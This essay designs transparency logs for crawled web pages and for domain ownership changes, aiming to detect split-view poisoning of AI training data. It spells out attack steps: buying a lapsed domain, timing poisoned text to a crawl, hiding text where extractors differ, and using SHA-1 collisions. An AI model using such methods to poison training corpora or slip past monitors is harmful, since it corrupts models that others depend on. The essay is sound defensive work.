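The same trick would work on a crawl log if its users trusted the earliest logged copy of a page over later ones. Suppose the new owner of the bee club's domain published poisoned text on a page that no crawler had saved, waited for the first crawl and then replaced the text with an article about honey. The poisoned text would have the older entry, so users would trust it and suspect the honey article.

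## Choosing what to record for each crawled page

In their paper on split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing the address, caption and hash of every item in a link-list dataset in a public log, "akin to certificate transparency". The log would expose a maintainer who gives different users different lists, and would help outsiders find wrong captions and lapsed addresses. They suggested similar logs for snapshot datasets, and for the download tools so that nobody could give selected users a malicious version.

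The proposal is a single paragraph and leaves the design open. Its three fields would show that the bee club's page had changed between two entries. To judge the change, a monitor would also need to know when the crawler saved each version, how the server responded and who held the domain at the time.

### A filled-in entry

An entry for the bee club's page might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

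```
address        https://beeclub.example/hives.html
redirected to  (none)
fetched        2026-03-11 09:14:22 UTC
status         200
body           48,213 bytes, complete
body hash      SHA-256  5b0c91e7d2a64f18...
text hash      SHA-256  e29a770d3c15b86b...
extractor      example-extractor 3.2
crawler        ExampleBot 2.1, Frankfurt
stored in      archive file 04217, offset 118203554
registration   entry 88214 in the registration log
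```

Common Crawl already records much of this. *cc host dataset*, a third-party table of its captures on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has columns for the address, redirect, status, time, size, hash and position in the archive. It also has a column for truncation, which matters because the crawler cuts pages off at a size limit that rose from 1 MiB to 5 MiB in March 2025, according to Common Crawl (2025). An unchanged 3 MiB page would therefore have different hashes before and after that date. Unless the entry records that the first copy was incomplete, a monitor would mistake the difference for a change to the page.

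The status is the code the server returns with each response, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. A log should include failures, because a gap is often the first sign that a domain has lapsed. Common Crawl keeps unsuccessful responses in separate files, which took up 2.63 TiB in the August 2026 crawl, according to Paris (2026). But a domain no longer in the DNS returns no response, so the crawler would have to write its own entry for the failed lookup.

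Redirects need their own field because a domain's buyer may send every old address to a page on another site. The entry should also record the crawler's name and location. Many servers return different pages to visitors from different countries, so a monitor who finds two different hashes has to rule out a change in the crawler's location, such as from Frankfurt to Virginia, as the cause.

The last line of the entry points to a separate record of who held the domain. All the pages on a domain share the same registration details, so copying them into every entry would be wasteful. The registration log also has its own update schedule, so it can record a sale that happens between two crawls.

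An entry for an image in a link-list dataset would also need the caption as readable text, because nobody could tell from a hash that the caption was wrong. In either kind of log, the crawler's operator should sign its submissions so that nobody else can add entries in its name.

### Exact hashes and harmless changes

The body hash covers the file the server sent, without the HTTP headers. Headers usually include the current date, so hashing them would make every capture look new. The crawler should decompress the file before hashing it, because a server may compress the same page differently for different visitors.

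An exact hash changes for many harmless reasons, such as when a website resizes a picture or saves it in another format. Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million images from CC3M and downloaded them again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who rejected every mismatch would have kept a third of the original dataset.

A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value. COYO-700M includes hashes of this kind. However, an attacker can design a picture that looks quite different to a person but has the same perceptual hash as the original. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

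Tolerance also depends on the threshold the user sets. The researchers used CLIP similarity to compare LAION-400M as released in November 2021 with their own download from April 2022. They counted an image as modified if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. By that standard, 175 million images, more than two in five, had changed in about five months.

The case for exact hashes is stronger if a monitor also knows when domains changed owners. Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for signs of past attacks by looking for domains that hosted more than ten of the dataset's images and had changed both their images and their owner. The perceptual comparison found one, owned by a squatter who returned an advertisement in place of every image. Exact hashes flagged two more, but both were false alarms. Their DNS records had lapsed temporarily, and the same owners had only re-encoded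 the images.

Exact hashes flagged 1.8 million images when used alone but only two extra domains when combined with ownership data. The dataset was small, and crawled pages change more often than images do. Still, the result suggests that a log can record exact hashes without overwhelming its monitors with alerts, as long as nobody treats a mismatch alone as an alarm. For images, also recording a perceptual hash would help monitors decide which mismatches to check first.

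### Hashing the text of a page

Exact hashes work less well for web pages than for images, because many pages contain adverts, visitor counts or security codes that change with every visit. A second hash, computed from the extracted text that developers train on, would stay the same when only the adverts changed.

The text hash depends on the extractor, the program that separates the article from the menus around it. If the log's operator installed a new version that handled line breaks differently, millions of unchanged pages would get new hashes on the same day. Each entry must therefore name the extractor and its version, and the operator must keep old versions available so that others can recompute the hashes.

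Laboratories use different extractors, and an attacker could exploit the differences. The new owner of the bee club's domain could put text in a part of the page that the log's extractor discards but a laboratory's extractor keeps. This would change the laboratory's training data and the body hash, but not the text hash. A log should record both hashes, because the body hash is needed to verify a copy and the text hash helps pick out changes that are more likely to matter.

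Small edits still change a text hash completely. Some fingerprints measure how similar two texts are, but an attacker can exploit their tolerance for small edits. A comment as short as those Graf and colleagues inserted would barely change the fingerprint of a long article.

For a snapshot dataset, monitors can avoid the problem by comparing the pages themselves. The archive holds both the March and June versions of the bee page, and the log entries give the file and position of each. A monitor can use the hashes to find pages that changed, then fetch both versions and see which words are new. A similarity fingerprint is worth the space it takes up mainly in logs of link-list datasets, where there may be no saved copy.

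### One entry per page or per archive file

Common Crawl packs its pages into large archive files. According to Vaughan (2025), in *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, that crawl had 2.42 billion pages in 100,000 WARC files, or about 24,200 pages in each file of roughly 0.9 GiB. A log could record one hash per file instead of one per page:

| | One entry per page | One entry per file |
|---|---|---|
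| Entries for the July 2025 crawl | 2.42 billion | 100,000 |
| Average rate over a month | About 900 a second | One every 26 seconds |
| Data needed to check one page | The page and a short proof | The whole file and a short proof |
| Reveals alteration of the archive | Yes | Yes |
| Reveals that a page changed between crawls | Yes | No |

Recording file hashes would take few resources and would protect the archive against later tampering, but it can't expose a repurchased domain. Each crawl produces new files with a different mix of pages, so all the file hashes change every month whether or not the bee page does.

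A third design combines the low entry rate of file hashes with the detail of page hashes. For each archive file, the crawler's operator builds a Merkle tree from the page records and submits only the tree's root to the log. A file with 24,200 pages needs a tree of 15 levels, and a log with 100,000 entries needs another 17. Proving that a page is in the log would therefore take up to 32 hashes, the same as in a log with one entry per page. The log would receive only one entry every 26 seconds, far below the rates that certificate logs already handle.

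The weakness of this design is that monitors can't learn anything from a root without the page records, which the operator would have to publish as ordinary files beside the log. The operator could log a root and then lose or withhold the records behind it, and the witnesses would not notice because they check only that the log grew correctly. Laboratories could guard against this by refusing to use any archive file until a monitor they trust confirms it has downloaded the matching page records.

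### The hashes that datasets already publish

Publishing hashes achieves little if download tools ignore them. Before the 2023 paper, only PubFig and FaceScrub, the two smallest datasets in the study, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. The PubFig script checked them only if the user ran a separate program.

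Hashes can also be computed from the wrong data. LAION-5B's maintainers released a version with hashes computed from the text of each image's URL and caption. Those hashes stay the same whatever image the server returns, so they don't protect against a domain's new owner who replaces the images.

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images. Of the ten datasets in the study, that left COYO-700M with only perceptual hashes and VGG Face with none. The researchers also added an option to the download tool img2dataset that checks each image against its hash.

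Some of these hashes may have been computed after domains had already changed hands. Carlini and colleagues note that nobody saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so its hashes probably describe a later download. A log entry with a witnessed date would at least let users see how long after collection someone computed the hash.

MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC all appeared after the first version of the paper, but none had cryptographic hashes when the researchers revised it. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their images were already on expired domains.

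Anyone logging Common Crawl's pages could reuse the hash that already accompanies each capture, but should first check which hash function produced it. Web archives have long used SHA-1, and researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A domain owner could prepare a harmless page and a malicious one with the same hash, let the crawler log the harmless page, and later replace it with the malicious one. A new log should therefore compute its own SHA-256 hashes.

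### Common Crawl's blockchain plan

In October 2024, Common Crawl announced a partnership with Constellation Network, a blockchain company, to make its archive verifiable. They planned to start with a subset of the crawl data, using a system then running on a test network, according to AAP's *Common Crawl Foundation and Constellation Network Announce Partnership*.

That December, Constellation Network (2024) announced the launch of a custom blockchain for the project and described it as an immutable archive of internet data. It promised that the partners would make validation part of Common Crawl's standard releases over the coming months. In April 2025, Common Crawl described a more modest plan to publish hashes of its data on the blockchain so that anyone could check a copy, and expected to do so later that year.

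The two organisations do not appear to have delivered it. Common Crawl did not announce a finished system on its blog between mid-2025 and September 2026. The site menu on Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists indexes, web graphs and a record of opt-out requests, but no verification service. Some hashes may exist on Constellation's blockchain, since the company's December 2024 announcement pointed readers to its transaction viewer for evidence. But Common Crawl has not announced a way for a laboratory to check a current release against them.

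A working version would still be useful, especially as copies of the data spread. In 2026, Common Crawl began experimenting with distributing its April crawl through Hugging Face as well as Amazon's cloud, and published hashes would let users check that the two copies match. Whether the plan could help expose repurchased domains depends on what the hashes cover. If they cover whole archive files, they would have the same limits as a log with one entry per file.

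### Records made later in the pipeline

Other projects record what happens to data after it is collected. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel's research laboratory for documenting how a developer made a model. The system treats the dataset as one of several components, alongside the training code and settings. Each step that transforms a component, such as filtering or training, must produce a signed record. Atlas uses trusted hardware (processors that can prove which program they ran) and keeps the records in a transparency service.

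With these records, an auditor could discover that a cloud provider had altered a dataset before training. But Atlas does not record what web servers returned to a crawler, so a page that was malicious when the crawler saved it would pass through every later step with valid records. A crawl log would therefore complement Atlas by covering the path from the web server to the dataset, while Atlas covers the path from the dataset to the model.

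*Datasig*, which the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, condenses a whole dataset into a short fingerprint. It hashes every item and uses MinHash to choose 400 values that represent the set. Datasets with many identical items share many of these values, so comparing their fingerprints gives an estimate of their overlap. In one test on images of handwritten digits, Datasig estimated the overlap between a full training set and half of it at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%.

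Datasig could help establish which version of a corpus a laboratory used, but its margin of error of about 5% makes it far too coarse to detect poisoning. In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, 5% is 108 million pages, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. A Datasig fingerprint also can't prove that a particular page is in the dataset.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model developer put every item of training data into a Merkle tree and publish the root. The developer can later prove that a given item was or was not in the tree without revealing the others. Building the tree took 96 seconds for 100 million items, the most the researchers could fit in memory, though they expect that a disk-based version could handle billions. If a crawl log exposed a poisoned page, a developer could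 use such a tree to show its customers that it had not trained on that page.

Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that their design does not force a developer to build the tree from the data it really used. Web pages add another difficulty, because the proof applies only to an exact item. A developer that had removed the menus from the poisoned page before training could truthfully prove that the original page was not in its tree. The proof would be informative only if the developer also disclosed how it had processed the text, or kept the log's entry number with every item.

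### When a page has to be removed

An append-only log conflicts with legal demands to delete data. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents US digital publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting the publishers' content and remove protected material from its datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*; Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Individuals may also ask for the removal of pages that contain their personal details.

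Common Crawl does not currently delete pages from its published archive. Its *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to a critical article in The Atlantic, explains that the organisation can't edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections* reports that The Atlantic's reporter found no content file that appeared to have changed since 2016. Both sides agree that the old pages are still in the archive, though they disagree about whether Common Crawl misled publishers.

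Deletion would be easier if the log hashed individual pages rather than whole archive files. With one hash per file, removing the bee page would change the file's hash, and users could no longer verify the other 24,000 or so pages in it. With a tree of page records, the operator could delete the page but keep its hash, and every other page would still have a valid proof. Page-level hashing would therefore weaken Common Crawl's technical argument against deletion, although rewriting files across a multi-petabyte archive would still be a lot of work.

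After a page is deleted, someone could still use its remaining hash to confirm a guess about what the page said. If the page followed a standard template and only a telephone number was unknown, anyone could hash the page with each possible number until one matched. Meiklejohn and colleagues deal with a similar risk by hashing each item together with a random value, called a salt. A crawler's operator could publish the salt next to the page and delete both on request. Without the salt, nobody could test guesses against the hash.

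Salts make a log less useful to monitors if the operator chooses a new one for every capture, because an unchanged page would then get a different hash each month. If the operator instead used one permanent salt for each address, monitors could still compare the March and June captures of the bee page. But they could not tell from the hashes alone that ten club sites had published the same text, so they would have to hash the archived pages again without the salts. Salting also can't help with pages whose unsalted hashes are already in Common Crawl's published indexes, or with people who kept a copy of the salt.

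An address can also be sensitive, since it may include a person's name. The operator should keep the readable records in ordinary files, separate from the tree, which needs only the hash of each record. The operator could then delete a record without breaking the proofs for the others, because its hash would stay in the tree. The operator would need legal advice on whether a regulator would accept this as deletion, which may depend on whether anyone can still link the hash to a person.

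Deletion also gives attackers a way to hide evidence. After the crawler saved the poisoned bee page, the domain's new owner could demand its removal on copyright or privacy grounds, and monitors would lose the record they needed. To keep removals visible, the operator should add a new entry for each one, giving the number of the deleted record, the date and the legal basis. It should keep the domain name and the pointer to the registration log wherever the law allows. Common Crawl already publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received to alert people who use its data. A monitor could check a similar list for domains that changed owners shortly before the request arrived.

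## Recording when a domain changes owner

The last line of the bee club's page entry points to a record of who held the domain. A crawler can't supply that record because a web server's response doesn't identify the registrant. The registrar often knows when a domain changes owner, but it doesn't publish a history, so an outsider has to infer the change from other public data.

### Five signs of a new owner

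| Sign | What it reveals | Delay | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New creation date | Re-registration after release | Until the next query | The old owner registers the name again |
| Absence from the zone file, then return | The same, without a query for each domain | A day, sometimes several | A break in service under the same registration |
| Failed lookups, then success | The same, for endings with no public zone file | Weeks, if the observer first rules out faults | Outages and timeouts |
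| New name servers or registrar | Some sales without a lapse | About a day | A new hosting company, a merger of registrars |
| New certificate | A new owner setting up a secure site | Minutes to a day after issue | Routine renewals |

The creation date is the most reliable of these. Anyone can look it up through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), the successor to WHOIS. The registry sets the date, which changes only when the registry deletes the name and someone registers it again, according to Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*. An observer who checks the bee club's domain in September can therefore still learn that someone registered it on 1 June. But RDAP describes only the current registration. If the domain had changed hands twice since the last check, the log would have no record of the owner in between.

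A zone file is a registry's list of the active domain names under an ending, with the name servers that answer for each one. ICANN distributes the files for most generic endings once a day, so an observer can compare two days' files and see which names have disappeared or returned. *DarkDNS* (2024) warns that the files may be published days late. A name that someone registers and drops between two files never appears.

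DNS lookups work for any top-level domain, but one failed lookup is weak evidence that a domain has expired, so Carlini and colleagues required four failures. Even a domain that does lapse from the DNS can keep the same owner, as two CC3M domains did when they came back.

Name servers and registrars change for many reasons besides a sale. Ma and colleagues compared each day's DNS records with the next from August to October 2022 and found that 7,722 domains a day were leaving Cloudflare's certificate service alone. Since 2022, the Swedish Internet Foundation, which runs .se, has let DNS operators change the name servers of all the domains they serve without contacting the registrants. Registrar names are also unreliable. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that resellers and company mergers can alter them.

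Some of these false alarms should still be logged. *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* (Birge-Lee, 2026) describes how an attacker hijacked the cryptocurrency service eth.limo on 17 April 2026 by changing its name servers. The registrant stayed the same, but an attacker who controls a domain's name servers can decide what a crawler receives.

New certificates are easy to watch for because they appear in public logs. *DarkDNS* used those logs to find newly registered domains that were missing from the latest zone files. But sites also need a new certificate whenever the old one expires. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, and it plans to shorten them to 45 in February 2028, after which a site using them will need at least eight a year. A new certificate is therefore more useful as a prompt to check the domain's creation date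 than as evidence of a new owner.

### Inferring owner changes from old records

Ma and colleagues wanted to know how often a domain's former owner still held a valid certificate for it. A certificate remains valid until it expires, even if the domain changes owner, so the former owner could use it to impersonate the new owner.

The researchers used 4 billion WHOIS records from an industry partner, collected between January 2016 and July 2021 and covering 301 million .com and .net domains. They extracted every creation date for each domain and compared the dates with certificates in the public logs. When a creation date fell within a certificate's validity period, they concluded that the domain had changed owners while the old certificate was still valid. They found 7.7 million such certificates on 3.6 million domains, an average of 1,214 domains a day.

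That figure is a minimum for all owner changes, because it covers only two domain endings and leaves out every domain that had no valid certificate when its new owner registered it. The average also starts in 2013, but nearly all the certificates date from 2018 or later, so the rate was probably higher by the end of the period.

Foster and Ayrey, in *Lost and Found Certificates*, had tried in 2018 to extract more from old WHOIS records, including transfers without a lapse. They named the problem BygoneSSL. Their program compared successive records for a domain and applied these rules:

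| Change in expiry date | Other changes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | No change of interest |
| Under two days, either way | Any | Probably a glitch |
| Earlier by more than two days | Any | Transfer |
| Later by a whole number of years, give or take a day | Same email addresses | Renewal |
| As above | New email addresses because a privacy service started or stopped | Renewal |
| As above | New email addresses, same registrar | Updated details |
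| As above | New email addresses, new registrar | Transfer |
| Later by any other period | Any | Transfer |

The rules work because registrations run for whole years, so a renewal changes only the year of the expiry date. The bee club's registration expired on 1 March 2026. If a stranger registers the name for a year on 1 June, the new expiry date is 1 June 2027. That is 15 months after the old one, so the change can't be a renewal.

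Foster and Ayrey acknowledge that the rules miss some changes of owner and report others that did not happen. If the club had sold its domain partway through a term, the expiry date would not have moved, and the program would have ignored the sale even if the email address and registrar had changed. The email rules have also become less useful since 2018, because public records no longer include most contact details.

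Researchers tested about 3 million domains and found that 0.45% had a certificate older than the current registration. One of these domains was stripe.com, where a certificate from 2010 was still valid after the payments company took over the name. The researchers also adapted a certificate monitor so that a domain's owner could enter the date of acquisition and receive a warning about any certificate already valid on that date. A log of owner changes could supply those dates for everyone.

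### Combining zone files, lookups and RDAP

The May 2026 study of "zombie" links, by Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, goes further by combining three sources. It uses zone files for 1,291 endings from 2021 onward, daily DNS lookups, and 149 million RDAP answers about 113 million domains. For each domain, an algorithm reconstructs past registrations in four steps:

1. Mark every day on which the domain was in the zone file or answered a lookup.
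2. Treat each unbroken run of marked days as a possible registration.
3. Correct the runs using RDAP. A creation date in the middle of a run splits it, and a reply that the name is unregistered keeps the runs on either side apart.
4. Join runs that are less than 80 days apart, unless RDAP shows that they are separate registrations.

The 80-day limit matches the usual time from expiry to release, but a domain can change owners with a much shorter gap in the zone file. The bee club's domain would leave the file when redemption began on 15 April and return after its sale on 1 June, about 47 days later. Without the 1 June creation date from RDAP, the algorithm would join the two runs and miss the new owner. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues chose the long limit because wrongly declaring an owner change would have harmed their results more than missing one.

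The study applied the method to 52.2 million certificates for 23.6 million newly registered domains, collected between 1 October 2025 and 15 April 2026. About 675,000 certificates outlasted the registration they were issued under. For 33,000 of those, someone registered the domain again before the certificate expired or was revoked.

The researchers contacted each server daily at its last known IP address to see whether the old certificates were still in use. In 7,300 cases, the server continued to present the old certificate after the domain had been re-registered, for a median of 49 days. This count is a minimum, because a server could have moved to another address. It does not measure attacks, because an impostor would also need a way to direct visitors to the old server, and the study did not examine what the servers contained.

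The sample contains only new domains, so it is a poor guide to how often established sites like the bee club's change hands. Nearly four in five of the domains that produced a zombie certificate disappeared within 18 days of registration, and many of these were probably bought for abuse or on trial. The method is more useful than the rates to someone building a log, but its accuracy is unknown because the researchers were still trying to obtain a registry's true registration history to test it against.

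### PyPI's checks before a name is released

PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, uses domain status to protect its users' accounts. Users often have an email address at a domain they own. If that domain lapses, whoever buys it can set up a mail server, request a password reset and take over the account. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* reports that this happened to at least one project in 2022.

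After a bulk check of email domains in April 2025, PyPI began checking them daily in early June using a commercial domain-status service. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and won't send password resets to them. By August, it had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses.

Using redemption as the trigger lets PyPI act before a stranger can register the name. If the old owner recovers the domain, the false alarm does little harm, because the user can verify the address again. PyPI also mentions a 30-day interval, so the daily job presumably checks each domain about once a month. Redemption lasts 30 days, so a monthly check should fall within it, but with almost no margin for delay.

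A crawl log could record redemption in the same way, as a warning that the next version of a page may come from someone else. PyPI says it will not detect a transfer without an expiry, because it assumes that both parties are acting together legitimately. A crawl log could not assume this, because the bee club might sell its domain in good faith without knowing what the buyer planned to publish. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues cite a recent case in which an attacker bought a company that made a WordPress plugin used on more than 20,000 sites, then released versions containing a software backdoor, a hidden way to gain access.

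### Changes that leave little or no trace

A domain keeps its creation date when it is sold privately, or when the registrar sells it after expiry but before deletion. An attacker who buys an expired domain at a registrar's auction could therefore avoid both PyPI's redemption check and the strongest sign of a new owner in RDAP. Ma and colleagues call these registrar sales opaque and could not measure them. No one seems to know what share of owner changes happens through either kind of sale, so it is unclear how complete a log based on creation dates would be.

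A change in the registrant's name would reveal many of these sales, but public records rarely include the name. Registries and registrars began hiding personal details widely when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and many registrants also use privacy services that put their own details in the record. Some records still contain other clues, such as the customer's email address. *Domijn* (2026) tested ten registrars by registering Dutch domains with them and found that eight showed this address in the public record. According to the study, this will probably change under a newer policy from the Dutch registry. A log that republished such addresses would also create a privacy problem.

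The available registration data varies by country domain. RDAP responses for Germany's .de omit the registration date, and Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server. Most country registries also do not share their zone files through ICANN's service, though the Swedish Internet Foundation publishes the full zone files for .se and .nu. For a .de domain, an outsider may have only DNS lookups, which would miss a quick re-registration unless the name servers changed.

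The opposite error can occur when an owner loses a domain and gets it back. If the club recovers its name during redemption, the zone file shows a gap, but the creation date in RDAP stays the same, which shows that the name was not released to a new owner. If the club waits until release and registers the name again, the creation date changes just as it would for a new owner. Ma and colleagues consider this second case unlikely, because an owner who wanted the name would normally renew it before strangers could compete for it.

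Control of a page can also change without any change to the domain's registration. Suppose the club had published its pages at beeclub.bloghost.example, a subdomain belonging to a blogging company. The company could give the abandoned address to another customer while remaining the registrant of bloghost.example. Control also changes when someone takes over a hosting account, or when a university reassigns a department's subdomain. Registries have no record of these changes. Only the hosting company could log them, and a monitor without its help would have to infer them from changes in the page.

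### Three proposals for a public log

No public append-only log of domain owner changes appears to exist. There are historical databases, such as dns.coffee, which supplied the zone files for the zombie study. The registries that allocate IP addresses also offer historical views of their records, according to BTW Media's *registry logs as evidence after an incident*. Engineers have proposed something closer to Certificate Transparency for domains since at least 2019.

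In 2019, a project called DNS Transparency asked registries to publish changes to their zones in near real time, without contact details. Its *Creating an audit trail for DNS record changes* proposed a raw feed of all changes and filtered alerts for domain owners, and planned a trial with registry partners. In 2021, Sommese and Jonker, in *DNS Transparency Logs*, suggested adding registrars and registration dates. They pointed out that registrars already report every change to registries through a standard protocol, which means much of the infrastructure already exists. The difficulty is separating data that is safe to publish from personal data and commercial secrets, such as each registrar's market share.

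ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) is now considering the idea, mainly out of concern about hijacking, in which attackers change a domain's name servers through the registry or registrar without the owner's knowledge. In ICANN's *SSAC Work Session (3 of 3)* (2026), a transcript of a meeting on 10 June, members discuss three kinds of data: zone data such as name servers, registration data such as dates and locks, and "registrant indicators", which might link a registrant's domains without naming the person. The members had not decided whether to recommend publishing the indicators.

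They also discussed who should publish. SSAC's *DNS Transparency WP* (2026), the slides for the session, compares a central collection point with separate feeds from each registry and registrar. A central service would be simpler to use but expensive to run, and it would be a single point of failure. With separate feeds, each operator would keep control of its data, but users would have to find and combine all the feeds. Warren Kumari, who had worked on the 2019 project, preferred the central version but said ICANN would have to make it compulsory, which was "basically never going to happen". The Swedish registry had shown interest in publishing its own feed.

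Rick Wilhelm objected that such data could help criminals, because people who have just registered a domain are busy setting it up and may trust a fake message from their registrar or host. About 20 years earlier, a Verisign service that published rapid zone updates had led to abuse. Gautam Akiwate, one of the work party's leaders, replied that attackers can already find new domains in certificate logs, since about 70% of domains have a certificate.

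A log for training data could avoid much of this dispute by publishing late. Hijack victims need a warning within minutes, but a laboratory using a monthly crawl could wait a week or two, by which time most new owners would have finished setting up. The two groups' needs differ more sharply over historical data. The SSAC has not settled whether the system should keep it or only stream live changes, and a live stream alone would be useless to someone checking a page from two years ago.

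A more basic objection comes from Hallam-Baker (2021), who argued in *Blockchain Address Transparency with DNS* that nobody can add an append-only log to an existing registry, least of all a third party. His own design, described in the IETF's *Mesh Discovery Service* (2021), is a new kind of name registry that is itself a Merkle tree, so a registration takes effect when it enters the log. An entry in an outside log of .com would not register a name, and if the log differed from Verisign's database, the database would determine who held the name.

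This objection is sound when a log is used to settle ownership, but a crawl log only needs to preserve dated observations that monitors can compare with pages. It can also begin with partial coverage. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, notes that Certificate Transparency could spread gradually because software could accept a certificate without processing the log data, and suggests that something similar might be possible for the DNS.

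### An entry for the bee club's new owner

An entry for the June registration might look like this, again with invented values:

```
entry           131907
domain          beeclub.example
event           registered again after deletion
happened        2026-06-01 10:22:05 UTC
observed        2026-06-02 04:10:37 UTC
creation date   2011-03-01 -> 2026-06-01
registrar       Registrar A -> Registrar B
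name servers    ns1.hostone.example -> ns1.hosttwo.example
registrant tag  (not available)
evidence        RDAP response, SHA-256 91c4e0b7...
                absent from zone files, 16 April to 1 June
submitted by    ExampleWatch, outside observer
previous entry  88214
```

The event field records only a new registration, because that is all the observer could establish and the owner may not have changed. The entry would still be true if the club had bought its own name back. This caution matters because the log is append-only, so an observer who wrongly announced a new owner could add a correction but not remove the claim.

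The entry needs both the time of the registration and the time the observer noticed it, because a crawler can save pages in between. If a crawler saved the bee page on the afternoon of 1 June, the page came from the new registrant, even though the observer did not notice the registration until the next day. Monitors should compare each page's fetch time with the time of the event, and recheck pages already in the log whenever a late entry arrives. An observer that has only DNS lookups has to record the event time as a range, from the last lookup that showed the old name servers to the first that showed the new ones.

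The RDAP response can stay in an ordinary file, with contact details removed before hashing. The registrant tag would be empty for now. If registrars supplied one, a monitor could detect that the same buyer had acquired ten lapsed club sites. Without it, the monitor would have to look for domains that share name servers and a registration date, and at a large registrar those domains may belong to thousands of unrelated customers.

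If a log records only changes, the lack of an entry for a domain after March could mean that nothing changed or that nobody checked. The observer should therefore also publish a daily list of the domains it checked successfully and log one hash of the whole list. Checks that failed because of rate limits or missing servers would then appear as gaps in coverage rather than as stable ownership.

### Who could supply the entries

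Registries could report new registrations, deletions and name server changes as they happen, for every domain under their endings. Some would still miss private sales. Verisign's .com and .net are "thin" registries, which hold the registrar, dates, status and name servers but not the registrant's contact details, as IETF's *DNRD-AP* (2022) describes. If the bee club sold a .com name to another customer of its registrar, Verisign might see no sign of the sale.

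The registrar is better placed to report that sale, because it holds the customer's account and contact details. It could also supply the registrant tag. But a log would need many registrars to cooperate, and some of them profit from selling expired names and may not want to publicise those sales. Even a willing registrar could miss a change of owner if the buyer acquires the company that owns the domain, or takes over the login, and leaves the registered details alone.

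Outside observers could start recording ownership changes without anyone's permission, using the same sources as Thottungal Valapu and colleagues. They would miss most sales in which the registration didn't lapse, and almost all changes under some country-code domains. But their re-registration entries would be easy to check, because a creation date stays in RDAP until the registry next deletes the name. A second observer could expose an invented re-registration with a single query. A past DNS lookup can't be checked this way, so entries based only on lookups should come from at least two independent observers.

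The three kinds of supplier could write to the same log if each signed its own entries, and monitors could give more weight to a registry's report than to a guess based on name servers. Sweden would be a sensible place to try this, because the .se registry is interested in publishing its changes and outsiders could check them against its open zone files.

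## Turning the two records into an alarm and a response

A monitor that has both records, the hashes of crawled pages and the dated changes of registration, can look for pages where the content and the owner changed together. It should flag a page when both of these conditions hold:

```
hash of later capture  ≠  hash of baseline capture
baseline fetch time  <  owner change  <  later fetch time
```

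The bee club's page meets both conditions. The crawler saved the baseline on 11 March, a new registration began on 1 June, and the capture from mid-June has a different hash. If the ownership log gives only a range of dates for the new registration, the monitor should flag the page whenever that range overlaps the interval between the two captures.

The monitor has to compare each new capture with the baseline, because a comparison with the previous month's capture would raise an alarm only once. By July the new owner's page would match June's. The monitor must also keep the baseline through long periods when the domain doesn't load. The security company Infoblox describes a content-delivery domain that a marketing service let expire. Major media sites still linked to it, and those links failed for years until a criminal group bought the domain in February 2026 and began sending visitors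 to malware. A monitor that had discarded its baseline after a year of failed visits would have had nothing to compare the new content with. Once a reviewer has accepted a new owner's page, that capture can become the baseline for later comparisons.

Pages the new owner adds at new addresses have no baseline, so the rule as written skips them. The monitor should therefore raise one alarm per domain and list the added pages with the changed ones.

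### The search for past attacks

Carlini and colleagues tried a version of this rule on two image datasets, using the purchase dates in WHOIS records to detect new owners. In CC3M, a perceptual comparison of the images flagged only one domain, which served the squatter's advertisement. Comparing exact hashes flagged two more domains, both of which had lapsed harmlessly. No one seems to have repeated the search since.

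For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the numerical summaries that CLIP had produced for the original images, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. Of the 5.6 million domains, 4.1 million hosted at least one changed image by April and 4.2 million by August. They inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners, others were for sale or had redacted records, and none looked malicious.

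Finding no attacks in the sample offers only limited reassurance. If the sample had included 3,000 randomly chosen domains, finding no attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%, or some 4,000 domains. Redacted records can also hide a change of owner. Both LAION downloads predate the 2023 paper that publicised the attack, so they can't show whether anyone tried it afterwards.

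A similar combination of signs has narrowed a search outside AI. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues examined 31,853 publisher names in the Java repository Maven Central and found 214, under 1%, with new releases after someone had re-registered the matching domain. That is a manageable number to investigate. But Maven lets the old account holder keep publishing, so someone still has to establish whether a new release came from that account holder or the domain's new registrant.

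### What each half contributes

A warning sign is more useful the less often it appears without an attack. If an attacker always buys the domain and changes the page, and 80% of ordinary text pages change in some way between monthly crawls, a changed hash is only 1.25 times as likely under an attack as without one (1 ÷ 0.8). The 80% is an assumption, but adverts and dates alone could produce a similar figure.

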